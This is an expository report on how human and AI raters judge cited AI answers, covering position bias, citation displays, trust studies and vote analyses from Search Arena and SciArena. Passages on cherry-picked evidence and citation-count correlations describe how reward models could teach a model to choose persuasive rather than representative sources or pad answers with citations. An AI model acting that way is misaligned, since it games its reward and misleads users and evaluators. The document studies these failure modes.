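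### Left and right

Some raters may favour the answer on the left, or the one they read last. Most developers therefore place the answers at random, so that neither system benefits on average. Votes based on position still pull the win rate towards 50%, because they split evenly between the two systems. If raters decide 20% of votes purely by position and prefer system A in 65% of the rest, A's win rate is 62%.

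If several people judge each pair, the developer should randomise the order of the answers separately for each person. Otherwise they all see the same answer first, and a majority vote can't cancel a shared tendency to favour an answer because of its position.

The simplest test for a preference for one side is to count how often raters choose the left answer. If they have no such preference, random placement and 1,000 independent untied votes should give a share between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. The test should also cover individual raters, because one person's preference for the left can cancel another's for the right. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) used a statistical model to identify which of 94 people comparing the ages of faces in photographs had the strongest left or right habits.

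Another test is to show raters the same pair twice, reversing the order the second time. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did this with people on 15 pairs. But people often change their minds even when the order stays the same, so a changed verdict doesn't prove an order effect. A better sign of one is that raters choose the left answer both times much more often than the right answer both times.

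The evidence on human raters suggests that answer order has a small effect in side-by-side comparisons, but it isn't conclusive. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Most of the gap came from "slightly better" votes, as expected if order matters mainly when the answers are close. But the researchers acknowledge that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The second answers also got higher helpfulness scores more often, by a similar margin, which fits that explanation. An order effect could also have produced this pattern, because the annotators may have scored the answers in the order they saw them.

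Order can matter more in a list. In August 2009 Stack Exchange began ordering answers with equal scores at random instead of from oldest to newest. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment and found that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page, so the figure probably overstates the effect for a rater comparing only two.

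AI judges can be much more sensitive to order than people. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared pairs of summaries in both orders. They contradicted themselves by picking the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs. These figures aren't directly comparable to the five-point gap among Wang and colleagues' annotators, who saw each pair in only one order. Software can easily judge every pair in both orders, but doing this with people doubles the reading, so most human evaluations place the answers at random and count left and right votes.

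## What can a rater know about a source without opening it?

Raters' votes can only reflect what the raters could see. For an answer with citations, that depends on how much of each source appears on the screen.

Suppose someone asks where to keep tomatoes, and an answer includes the claim "Tomatoes lose their flavour in the fridge." It cites a page called "Storing tomatoes" on a university's website, which contains the sentence "Tomatoes kept in the fridge for a week had lost most of their flavour." The claim, page and sentence are all invented. Five things could be wrong with a citation like this:

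- The source is off-topic. The page is really about freezing tomato sauce.
- The site is unreliable. It belongs to a shop that sells tomato racks, not to a university.
- The claim goes beyond the quotation. The quoted sentence is only about chilled tomatoes turning mealy, which is a matter of texture.
- The quotation is out of context. The sentence before it explains that the test used unripe tomatoes.
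- The page doesn't exist. The model made it up.

### Which errors each display can reveal

| Error | No citation | Address or title only | Title and quoted passage | Link the rater may open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic source | No | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Unreliable site | No | Sometimes | Sometimes, if the site's name appears | Often |
| Claim goes beyond the quotation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
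| Quotation out of context | No | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Invented page | No | Rarely | Rarely | Usually |

Without a citation, raters can judge a claim about tomatoes only from what they already know. If they may use a search engine, as in WebGPT's comparison with Reddit answers, they can look for evidence about the claim, but they still can't tell where the model got it.

A source's web address and title give a rater a clue about its subject and publisher. For example, a rater might notice that a page belongs to a shop, or that its title is about freezing sauce. But they can't tell whether the page supports the claim it's cited for, or even whether it exists, because a made-up address on a real university's site looks as good as a genuine one.

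A quoted passage lets raters compare the claim with some evidence. They can see that a quoted sentence about mealy tomatoes doesn't cover flavour, but they can't see the page's sentence about unripe ones. They also have to trust that the passage is real, because without a software check a model could invent both the page and the quotation. GopherCite's software ensured that quotations were real, and so did WebGPT's, which stored an extract only if it found the same text on the page.

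A rater can find all five errors by opening a link, but only if they read enough of the page, and many people don't. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, had 12 students use nine AI systems and judge how accurate the answers were, without telling them to look at the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of reference use, with about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Paid raters may be more thorough than these students, but a developer who relies on links should record whether raters open them.

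### Why developers forbid visits

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

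| What people could see | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Share of answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

People with the paragraphs were 28% faster than those with the full article, and the differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The full article seemed to help more than the paragraphs with lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of the text, but that difference could also be due to chance.

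This is good evidence for showing passages, but it may be too favourable to systems that select their own quotations. The paragraphs came from a simple word-matching search algorithm that wasn't designed to make people accept the answer. GopherCite's quotations came from a model trained to produce answers that raters would prefer. In that respect they resemble the AI explanations, which mostly gave reasons to accept the answer. People who saw those explanations accepted far more answers than the 70% that were correct, and caught fewer of the errors.

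Another reason is consistency. Two raters who open the same page may read different parts of it, follow different links, or see different versions if the page is edited between their visits. If both see only the same passage, any disagreement comes from how they judge it.

Independent research is also hard. To check whether tomatoes really lose their flavour in the fridge, a rater would have to decide which varieties count, how long to store them and how to measure flavour. WebGPT's raters therefore judged whether a claim was supported rather than whether it was true, which only required reading the claim and the cited passage. Nakano and colleagues add that this improves agreement, so a developer can learn more from the same number of comparisons.

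The last reason is that raters who open the page may judge the answer on information the reward model lacks. Menick and colleagues gave their reward model the question, the claim and the quotation, but not the rest of the page, so that it had the same information as the raters. If half the raters opened the tomato page, found that the tomatoes were unripe and voted against the answer, while the other half voted for it without looking, the reward model would receive opposite verdicts on identical text, with nothing in that text to explain the difference.

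This argument is weaker than it looks. Votes from raters who open pages would be noisy for any one answer, but a reward model could still learn from thousands of them which kinds of quotation tend to be misleading, such as those that start halfway through an argument. A developer could also give the reward model more of the page. That took a lot of compute in 2022, but newer models can take in much longer texts.

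The main drawback of the ban on opening sources is that an answer with a misleading quotation gets the same votes as one with a fair quotation. A developer can estimate how often this happens by having a few raters open the sources for a random sample of pairs and counting how many of them change their verdicts.

### Supported but false

Even a rater who checks support perfectly can't tell from that check whether the source is right. On TruthfulQA, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers counted as plausible and supported, but only 22.2% counted as truthful and informative.

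The same test also shows what training a model to quote sources did for its accuracy. Menick and colleagues compared GopherCite with the original Gopher, which answered without citations:

| | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, no citations | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Gopher refused to answer more often than GopherCite, and a refusal counts as truthful but not informative. Among the informative answers to these questions, 26% of Gopher's and 23% of GopherCite's were true, so GopherCite's were no more likely to be right, even though it gave evidence each time.

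The answer that Red Bull gives you "wings" shows how a false claim can pass. The model quoted a sentence about the drink's slogan from a page the search had found, so the word "wings" appeared in both the claim and the quotation. The instructions told raters to leave the "supported" box empty if they knew an answer was false, so this one should have failed. The quotation itself identified the phrase as a slogan, so raters didn't need to open the page to catch the error, but they interpreted "supported" loosely. Menick and colleagues say their quality checks hadn't revealed the problem because the training data hadn't included cases like this.

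In another example, the problem was more with the display. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them". It quoted a sentence about Guy Montag, a fireman whose job is to burn banned books and the houses where they are hidden, from a page titled "Fahrenheit 451". A rater who knows Ray Bradbury's novel can tell that this is fiction, but nothing in the quotation shows it, and other raters would have had to open the page, where it was immediately clear.

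GopherCite did better when someone had already written about the misconception. When asked how much of the brain people use, it correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article that debunks the 10% myth. A system that must quote something therefore depends on which false beliefs people have already corrected in writing.

WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA questions were both true and informative 54% of the time, compared with 22% for GopherCite. Nakano and colleagues think WebGPT repeated fewer misconceptions than the original GPT-3 because Bing filters out some poor sources and their instructions told raters to prefer reliable ones. GopherCite's raters had to assume that the source was correct. The two systems differ in too many other ways for the instructions to explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a point in favour of letting raters see where a passage comes from. Even so, WebGPT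 told one questioner, based on an unreliable page, that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

### Cherry-picked evidence

A true quotation from a reliable page can still mislead if most other evidence points the other way. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages this, because a model gets more votes by choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if these don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. For example, if asked why tomatoes lose their flavour in the fridge, a model like this would look for reasons without checking whether they do. The researchers expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

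Menick and colleagues acknowledge that quoting evidence doesn't rule out cherry-picking. Their example is an answer that cites one study when several later ones failed to reproduce its result. A rater who doesn't know about the later studies has no reason to object.

GopherCite's method of choosing answers makes this more likely. It took up to ten pages from a search, wrote drafts based on each, and used a reward model to select the best. Suppose each page independently has a 10% chance of containing a passage that seems to support a particular false claim. The chance that at least one of ten pages does is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the reward model scores a draft citing that passage highest, the rater will see the passage and never learn about the other nine pages. Letting the rater open the link wouldn't solve this, because the contrary evidence is on pages the answer doesn't cite.

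Both teams suggest debate as a remedy, with one model looking for evidence for a claim and another looking for evidence against it. If the second model found a test in which ripe tomatoes kept their flavour, the rater could weigh the two passages. Debate could also help with claims that no short quotation can establish, such as Menick and colleagues' example, "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Supporting that claim would otherwise require a list of every president's occupations, but in a debate raters could accept it if the opposing model found no exception.

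*Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that offers readers something similar. It splits a complex sentence into separate claims, shows excerpts that support or contradict each one, and lets readers jump to the excerpt's place in the original document. Raters would have more to read, so showing quotations would save them less time. A simpler option is to add the sentences just before and after each quotation. In the tomato example, those sentences would reveal that the tomatoes were unripe, but they wouldn't provide evidence from other pages.

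### Trust in citations that people don't check

Citations may also affect raters who never use them. Nakano and colleagues worried that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, and that people would rely too much on those answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations increase trust and whether their relevance matters.

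The researchers recruited 303 people, who each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their choice. It answered in up to three sentences, and people rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some people got "valid" citations, which were top Google results for the text of the answer, while others got random addresses taken from earlier participants' questions. Even the valid pages weren't the model's sources, because the researchers searched for them after it had answered.

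Each citation appeared only as a number in brackets. People had to hover over it to see the web address, and the researchers counted hovering as checking. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%). For the rest, they knew there were citations but could not tell whether they were relevant.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so citations raised trust by about 0.4 points. The difference between one and five could easily be chance. However, these averages combine valid and random citations.

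According to the abstract, trust rose "even when the citations were random", but the evidence for that is less clear. The regression coefficients are +0.394 for having any citation and −0.268 for having random ones, which would mean that valid citations added 0.39 points and random ones 0.13. Cited answers as a whole would then have gained about 0.28 points, but they actually gained 0.41. Starting from the actual gain and keeping the same gap between valid and random citations gives an estimated gain of about 0.26 points for random ones.

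Random citations probably raised trust by between 0.1 and 0.3 points. The paper reports no direct test of whether this increase differs from zero. The margin of error would be about ±0.2 points if all ratings were independent, but it is wider because each person gave ten ratings. The experiment gives good evidence that citations in general raise trust, but only weak evidence that random ones do.

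The 0.268-point gap in trust between valid and random citations is also hard to explain, because people who didn't hover couldn't tell them apart. If the whole gap came from the roughly one in ten answers that people checked, trust in those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points, but it still averaged 7.55 when the citations were random. Chance differences between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got valid ones may account for much of the gap.

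Ding and colleagues compared random citations that people had checked with no citations, and found no significant difference (7.55 versus 7.73). That fits the idea that seeing an irrelevant address removes the benefit of citations. However, few people checked, and those who did may already have been suspicious.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) gives stronger evidence about bad links, from a larger experiment. Participants, a representative sample of US adults, saw AI search answers, with 4,927 people across all the versions tested. Adding references and clickable links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them. It made no detectable difference if the links were broken, invalid or made up. The effect of adding references and links was clear for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six topics,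 which included vaccines and gun control.

Participants in both experiments rated their trust in one answer at a time rather than choosing between two. If choices followed Ding and colleagues' ratings, an answer with citations would beat one without about 55% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because much of the variation in those ratings comes from differences between people and questions, which a side-by-side comparison removes. The effect of having citations should mostly cancel out when both answers have them, as in GopherCite's main task. It matters more when only one does, which helps explain why DeepMind selected Reddit answers with links and OpenAI removed WebGPT's citations.

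### Judging a page by its name

GopherCite's Reddit comparison let raters use a page's address or title to judge how reliable it was likely to be. This is sensible up to a point, since a university is a more reliable source on storing tomatoes than a shop that sells racks for them. But a publisher's good reputation is weak evidence that a particular page is accurate. Menick and colleagues warn that even Wikipedia contains errors, and that no list of approved sites could cover every claim.

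Ouyang and Narechania's results show that a source can have a good reputation without being useful. They scored 1,517 references from the nine AI systems on several qualities, each out of 4. The Chinese model Qwen came second for the authority of its sources (3.22), but last for their relevance (2.03) and accuracy (2.27). A rater who saw only the names of its sources would have thought well of them. The scoring method explains part of this gap, because references that didn't exist automatically got the lowest marks for relevance and accuracy but could still score well for authority. A rater who can't open links faces the same problem, since an invented page can carry a respected name. The scores came mainly from one researcher and date from July 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

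A label can also change how people judge the reasoning itself. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy. Some people read that a human had written the comments, others that an AI had, and others that the two had worked together. One group saw no label. People rated how logical each comment was on a five-point scale. These are the averages for the comments with fallacies:

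| Label | Rating of comments with fallacies |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by an AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by an AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The labels made little difference to comments without fallacies, so people who saw a human label were mainly more forgiving of bad arguments. They also spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests that they read less critically. If website names work the same way, a respected name would add little to a well-supported claim about tomatoes but could make a badly supported one more convincing. That is a guess, because Nahar and colleagues tested labels for authors, not websites.

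Later feedback can correct first impressions like these. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 people rated chatbot answers that came with different signs of reliability, including labels about sources and the chatbot's confidence. The signs had small effects on how people saw the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Raters in a preference study usually vote without learning this, so their votes reflect their first impressions.

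A developer can measure how much a source's name influences raters by showing some of them a passage under a university's name and others the same passage under a shop's. A change in the win rate would show that the name matters, but not that raters are wrong to use it. To test that, the comparison should include both passages that support the claim and passages that don't. If the claim is about flavour and raters choose a sentence about mealy texture in tomatoes more often when it carries the university's name, they are using the name in place of the evidence in front of them.

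## Do more citations and more words win votes regardless of quality?

On Search Arena, a public site where people compare AI systems that search the web, longer answers and answers with more citations tend to win. Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations there between 18 March and 8 May 2025, with 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries.

Unlike the raters for GopherCite and WebGPT, these people judged answers to their own questions. They knew what they wanted to find out, whereas a paid rater has to guess. But many couldn't have known whether an answer was right, since they asked because they didn't know. They could open the links and, at any point in the conversation, vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". They asked for a specific fact in only 19.3% of their questions. The rest were requests for things like analysis, recommendations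 or help with a task.

### How much length and citations mattered

The researchers added each feature of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model and estimated its coefficient. The last column of this table converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer with one unit more of the feature wins when the two models are equally strong.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
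| Length, all questions | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Length, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 53.9% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Citations that contradict their claim | Not significant | |

For length, the calculation is 1/(1 + e^−0.334), or 58.3%. The size of one unit depends on how the researchers scaled the feature. They followed a method from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), in which the group behind Chatbot Arena explained how it adjusts for length. If the two answers have lengths *a* and *b*, the method starts with

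(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*)

so only the ratio of the lengths matters. An answer of 390 words against one of 210 scores 0.3, and so does an answer of 130 words against one of 70. LMSYS then normalises this figure, most likely by dividing it by its standard deviation across all pairs. If the standard deviation is 0.3, then 390 words against 210 is a difference of one unit, and the longer answer should win 58.3% of the time. Without that last step, the same difference would be only 0.3 of a unit, and the longer answer should win 52.5%.

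The effects also varied with the type of question. Length had less than half its overall effect for factual lookups, where answers averaged 168 words. The number of citations had the largest effect for questions that asked for analysis and no significant effect for how-to questions. If users simply rewarded links, they would probably have done so for every type of question.

Longer answers also win more often on sites where citations aren't the main feature. On Chatbot Arena, LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, and no more than 0.031 for lists, headings or bold text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally asks users to choose between two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These raw figures aren't adjusted for any tendency of better models to write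 more.

By 29 January 2026, the leaderboard that Miroyan and colleagues started had 183,043 votes on 19 models, more than 14 times as many votes as in the original study. The coefficients in the table are still based on the votes and models of spring 2025.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Most worryingly, irrelevant citations seemed to help answers win votes almost as much as supporting ones. To label the citations, Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 English conversations for each of eight kinds of question, 780 in total, and downloaded more than 20,000 web pages. They excluded conversations with pages they couldn't download. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, split each answer into claims and matched each claim with the page it cited. It then compared the claim with the page's text and labeled the citation "support", "irrelevant" or "contradict". Human experts checked some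 of the labels.

None of these labels fits well when a citation almost supports its claim. Suppose an answer says that tomatoes lose their flavour in the fridge, and the cited page says only that they turn mealy. The page neither supports nor contradicts the claim, but it is relevant. Among the citations labelled "irrelevant", the researchers found loosely related sources, invented connections and claims that differed subtly from the page. A user could easily mistake some of these for support, even after opening the link.

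The sample is also too small to show that the two kinds of citation are equally persuasive. With 780 votes, the 95% margin on each coefficient is at least about ±0.14, so the true values could plausibly be 0.35 for supporting citations and 0.20 for irrelevant ones. Any labeling errors would make the two kinds look more alike than they are. Longer answers also have room for more citations of every kind, so both counts partly measure length unless the analysis controls for it.

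So the conclusion that users "do not distinguish" between the two kinds is too strong, though users may well give some credit for citations that prove nothing. Li and Aral's randomised experiment also suggests that they do, since references increased trust even when the links were broken. The result for contradicting citations is harder to interpret, because users may have overlooked them or there may have been too few to measure an effect.

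### Which sites users favoured

Miroyan and colleagues also sorted the cited sites into groups and estimated a coefficient for each, holding the number of citations constant. Technology sites such as Stack Overflow had a coefficient of 0.073, blogs and forums 0.061, social media 0.057, and Wikipedia −0.071. These effects are small. A one-unit increase in the Wikipedia variable would lower an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 48.2%.

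The negative sign is still surprising, given that DeepMind told GopherCite's raters to treat Wikipedia as always correct. The researchers read some of the losing answers and suggest two explanations, neither of which requires users to distrust Wikipedia in general. Wikipedia articles are often long and broad, so they may not address the question directly. They can also be out of date on current events. One user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages.

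The source groups are also rough. The Wikipedia group includes wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and the blog group includes any address containing the word "blog". In an earlier analysis of about 7,000 votes, Miroyan and colleagues adjusted for length, number of citations and source types together. Length and number of citations remained significant, but no type of source did.

King, Miroyan and Wu conclude in a blog post about the study that people trust answers with familiar sources, but that doesn't fit the result for Wikipedia, one of the most familiar sites on the web. A better explanation is that users preferred sources suited to their question, though the votes don't test this.

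### Researchers judging scientific answers

In August 2026, Hou and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result for the number of citations. They analysed votes from two collections in which researchers compared AI answers to scientific questions. In both, the voters could look at the cited sources.

The larger collection comes from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a site modelled on Chatbot Arena. For each question, the site finds up to 30 passages from scientific papers and gives them to two models, which each write an answer with citations. Hou and colleagues used 12,249 votes from 102 researchers, leaving out ties and pairs in which both answers were bad.

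The smaller collection comes from *ResearchQA* (2025), a set of 21,400 questions drawn from survey articles in 75 fields. Only 169 of the questions had a clear human preference between two cited answers. The 31 people who judged these had PhDs or were working towards them, and every pair consisted of one answer from GPT-4.1 mini and one from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Hou and colleagues measured the difference between the two answers on several features:

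- Citation count is the total number of citations, including repeats.
- Citation diversity measures how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. The formula is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each source's share of the citations.
- Citation age is based on the average publication date, and was available only for SciArena.
- Citation mismatch counts citation numbers with no entry in the reference list, and entries with no number in the text. They measured it only for ResearchQA.
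- Length is the number of characters.
- Unique content estimates how much of an answer's meaning the other answer doesn't cover.

An answer that cites eight papers once each has a diversity of 3, and one that cites a single paper eight times has a diversity of 0. Citing the eight papers twice each doubles the number of citations to 16 but leaves the diversity at 3.

This table shows how many percentage points the chance of winning changed when the difference in one feature rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

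| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Citation count | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citation age (older) | +0.7, not significant | |
| Citation mismatch | | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2, not significant | +21.4 |
| Unique content | +4.2 | −0.2, not significant |

The figure for citation count holds diversity constant, so it describes what happens when an answer cites much the same range of sources more often. It does not show that researchers dislike citations in general. Adding a new source usually raises both count and diversity. If both rose by one standard deviation, the chance of winning would go up by about 5 points in ResearchQA and down by about 2 in SciArena.

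The ResearchQA figures are much larger but less reliable. With only 169 votes, the 95% interval for citation count runs from −12.9 to almost exactly zero. The analysis of human votes also didn't control for which model wrote each answer. If one of the two models wrote longer answers and was also better for other reasons, the estimated effect of length would include those other reasons. Similarly, the estimated effect of mismatches could include the weaker model's other faults if most mismatches came from that model.

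### AI judges have different habits

Developers often replace human raters with AI judges, so Hou and colleagues had four open models choose between the same answers. Skywork is trained specifically to judge answers, while Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general models. They read the answers but couldn't open the sources. These are their results on SciArena, in percentage points:

| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
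|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Citation count | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4 (n.s.) | −0.4 (n.s.) | −12.8 |
| Length | −1.2 (n.s.) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0 (n.s.) |
| Unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

("n.s." means not significant.)

The three general models favoured longer answers, although the researchers showed no clear preference. Skywork didn't favour length, but it penalised answers with many citations much more than people did. A developer who replaced human raters with an AI judge would therefore get biases that depend on the judge. On ResearchQA, the AI judges also didn't penalise mismatched citations as strongly as the human raters did.

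Hou and colleagues then tested the AI judges by damaging the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and leaving its text unchanged. Impossible future dates, wrong past dates and scrambled titles each reduced the damaged answer's chance of being chosen by 6 to 20 points. Wrong past dates reduced it more than future dates did, although a future date is plainly an error. Swapping the links, so that titles led to the wrong pages, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. A judge that can't open links has little chance of detecting this fault, though it may be the most serious one for a reader who wants to check a claim.

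### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers held constant. Zhao and colleagues analyzed SciArena votes and found a slightly positive coefficient for citation count, 0.039, but they didn't measure diversity. When Hou and colleagues added diversity and the other features, the coefficient became negative. The same seems to have happened with length, which had a coefficient of 0.141 in Zhao and colleagues' analysis but no significant effect once Hou and colleagues included unique content. Voters seem to have liked what the extra words and citations added more than the words and citations themselves. The two analyses also used different methods and somewhat different sets of votes, so the added features may not explain the whole change.

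Search Arena's analysis didn't include diversity either, so its positive coefficient may largely reflect users' preference for answers with more sources. If so, the two groups could agree more than the signs of the coefficients suggest.

On Search Arena, each system does its own search, so an answer with more citations may come from a system that found and read more. SciArena gives both models the same passages, so a long list of citations there can't be a sign of a better search.

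These explanations don't account for how differently the two groups reacted to bad citations. Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to label the SciArena citations and found a coefficient of 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for those that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim. On Search Arena, irrelevant citations had a positive coefficient. The most likely reason is expertise. A researcher who asks about their own field may know the cited paper, or at least notice that its title doesn't fit the claim, while someone asking Search Arena about an unfamiliar subject has to open the page to check whether it's relevant. Different labelling could also explain some of the gap, since Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one group.

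Zhao and colleagues also point out that SciArena's coefficient for length is less than half of Search Arena's, and say that this makes SciArena's votes more reliable. That doesn't necessarily follow. If each team divides by the standard deviation in its own data, one unit is a smaller difference in length on the site where answers vary less. That site's coefficient would then be smaller even if voters on both sites cared equally about length.

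SciArena and Search Arena have both released votes, so the disagreement would be fairly easy to investigate. Someone could measure diversity, unique content and support the same way on both sites and fit the same formula to each set of votes.

### What these votes can't prove

The results on length and number of citations in human votes are all observational. No study added citations to answers at random to see whether more people chose them. The correlations could therefore have other causes, a problem illustrated by a finding from Scale AI. Users of its chat service were more likely to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something its analysis didn't measure could explain the pattern. For instance, a model may take longer because it is working out a better answer.

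A correlation between citations and votes can cause problems in training even if the citations themselves don't win votes. Suppose answers with many citations win only because the systems that wrote them had read more. A reward model trained on those votes can still learn to give higher scores to answers with more citations. Reinforcement learning may then teach a model to add citations without reading more, because that is the easier way to raise its score.

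### Matching the answers' length

The simplest way to reduce the effect of length on votes is to compare answers of similar length. DeepMind did this when it chose Reddit answers to compare with GopherCite's. A developer comparing two AI systems could keep only the pairs in which the answers' lengths are within, say, 10% of each other.

Comparing only answers of similar length can introduce a new bias. Suppose system A usually writes 400 words and system B usually writes 200. The matched pairs will mostly be ones where A wrote unusually little or B wrote unusually much. If A writes less when its search goes badly and B writes more when its search goes well, these pairs will make B look better than it is.

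Asking both systems for 250 words avoids this problem and gives a fair test of 250-word answers. But it doesn't show which system people would prefer in normal use, where deciding how much to write is part of the task.

Telling judges to ignore length seems to do little, at least when the judges are AI models. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence telling the judges not to let length influence them, at least 97% of verdicts stayed the same. People might respond better, but they may not know that length is affecting them.

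### Using one citation format

Each AI company has its own way of showing citations, which can reveal which system wrote an answer. Miroyan and colleagues therefore randomly showed each answer in either the company's own format or a standard one. This makes citation format one of the few features in these studies whose effect on human votes was tested by experiment.

In the analysis of about 7,000 votes, Miroyan and colleagues found a tiny effect in favour of the standard format, with a coefficient of 0.044, equivalent to winning 51.1% of the time. They report no significant effect in the later paper. Standardising the format is still worthwhile because it helps to hide the systems' identities and takes little effort, but it doesn't change how many citations an answer has.

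For SciArena, Zhao and colleagues told the models to write plain text without bold type or bullet points, then had another model put the answers into a consistent format. This second model could change a claim or move a citation to the wrong sentence, so a developer who uses this method should compare a sample of answers before and after reformatting.

### Adjusting the scores

Statistical adjustment keeps all the votes, but it can change rankings a lot. When LMSYS adjusted for length and formatting, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th on Chatbot Arena and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In the early Search Arena data, the scores of the top six models all fell after Miroyan and colleagues adjusted for length, citations and source types.

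Some researchers defend adjusting for length because it improves agreement with human votes. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes how to estimate which answer an AI judge would prefer if both were the same length. The adjustment raised the correlation between the judge's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. That is good evidence that the AI judge had favoured length more than people do. It can't show that people favour length too much, because the human votes were the standard of comparison.

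The main objection to adjusting human votes is that the longer answer may be better. LMSYS accepts this and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which could make an answer both longer and more accurate. SciArena provides some direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving o3, the top model on their site, and found that its strengths included fuller explanations of the cited papers and wider coverage of the question, both of which take more words. Among answers that had lost or that users had called bad, a lack of detail was one of the most common faults.

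The same objection applies to adjusting for the number of citations. Adjusting only for irrelevant citations would make more sense, but the result would then depend on a labelling model that can be wrong.

A developer can test this better by editing the answers. One edited version of each answer would lose its repetition and padding but keep every claim and source. Another would lose about the same length of useful explanation. Each rater would see the original or one of the edited versions, chosen at random, next to the same rival answer. If both cuts lowered the win rate equally, raters would be rewarding length itself, and adjusting for length would be justified. If only the loss of useful explanation lowered it, the longer answers would have deserved their votes.

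## Who should rate, and how often do raters agree?

The researchers who voted on SciArena tended to reject answers with irrelevant citations, while Search Arena's users did not. Different raters can therefore pick different winners, so a developer has to decide whose votes to collect. The usual way to check a group of raters is to measure how often they agree.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs and match on 64. Some of those matches would have happened even if both had guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

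κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each chose A 45 times, B 35 times and a tie 20 times. If their verdicts were independent, they would match on 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20², or 36.5%, of pairs. With observed agreement of 64%, kappa is (0.64 − 0.365)/(1 − 0.365) = 0.43, a bit less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Fleiss' kappa does the same for more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also works when some votes are missing, and it can count "A better" versus "tie" as a smaller disagreement than "A better" versus "B better".

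Correcting for chance can make agreement look much weaker. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people chose between two arguments on the same topic. They agreed 56% of the time, but guessing would give about 50%, and alpha was only 0.118. Chance agreement is higher when one verdict is very common. If two raters each tick "plausible" for 90% of answers, they will match 82% of the time by chance, so a raw agreement of 84% gives a kappa of just 0.11.

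The agreement rate also depends on how ties are handled. When one rater calls a tie and another picks an answer, a developer can count the pair as a disagreement, count it as half a match, or leave it out. *MindTailor* (2026) cites an earlier study of chatbot answers in which people agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them.

### Why near-equal answers lower agreement

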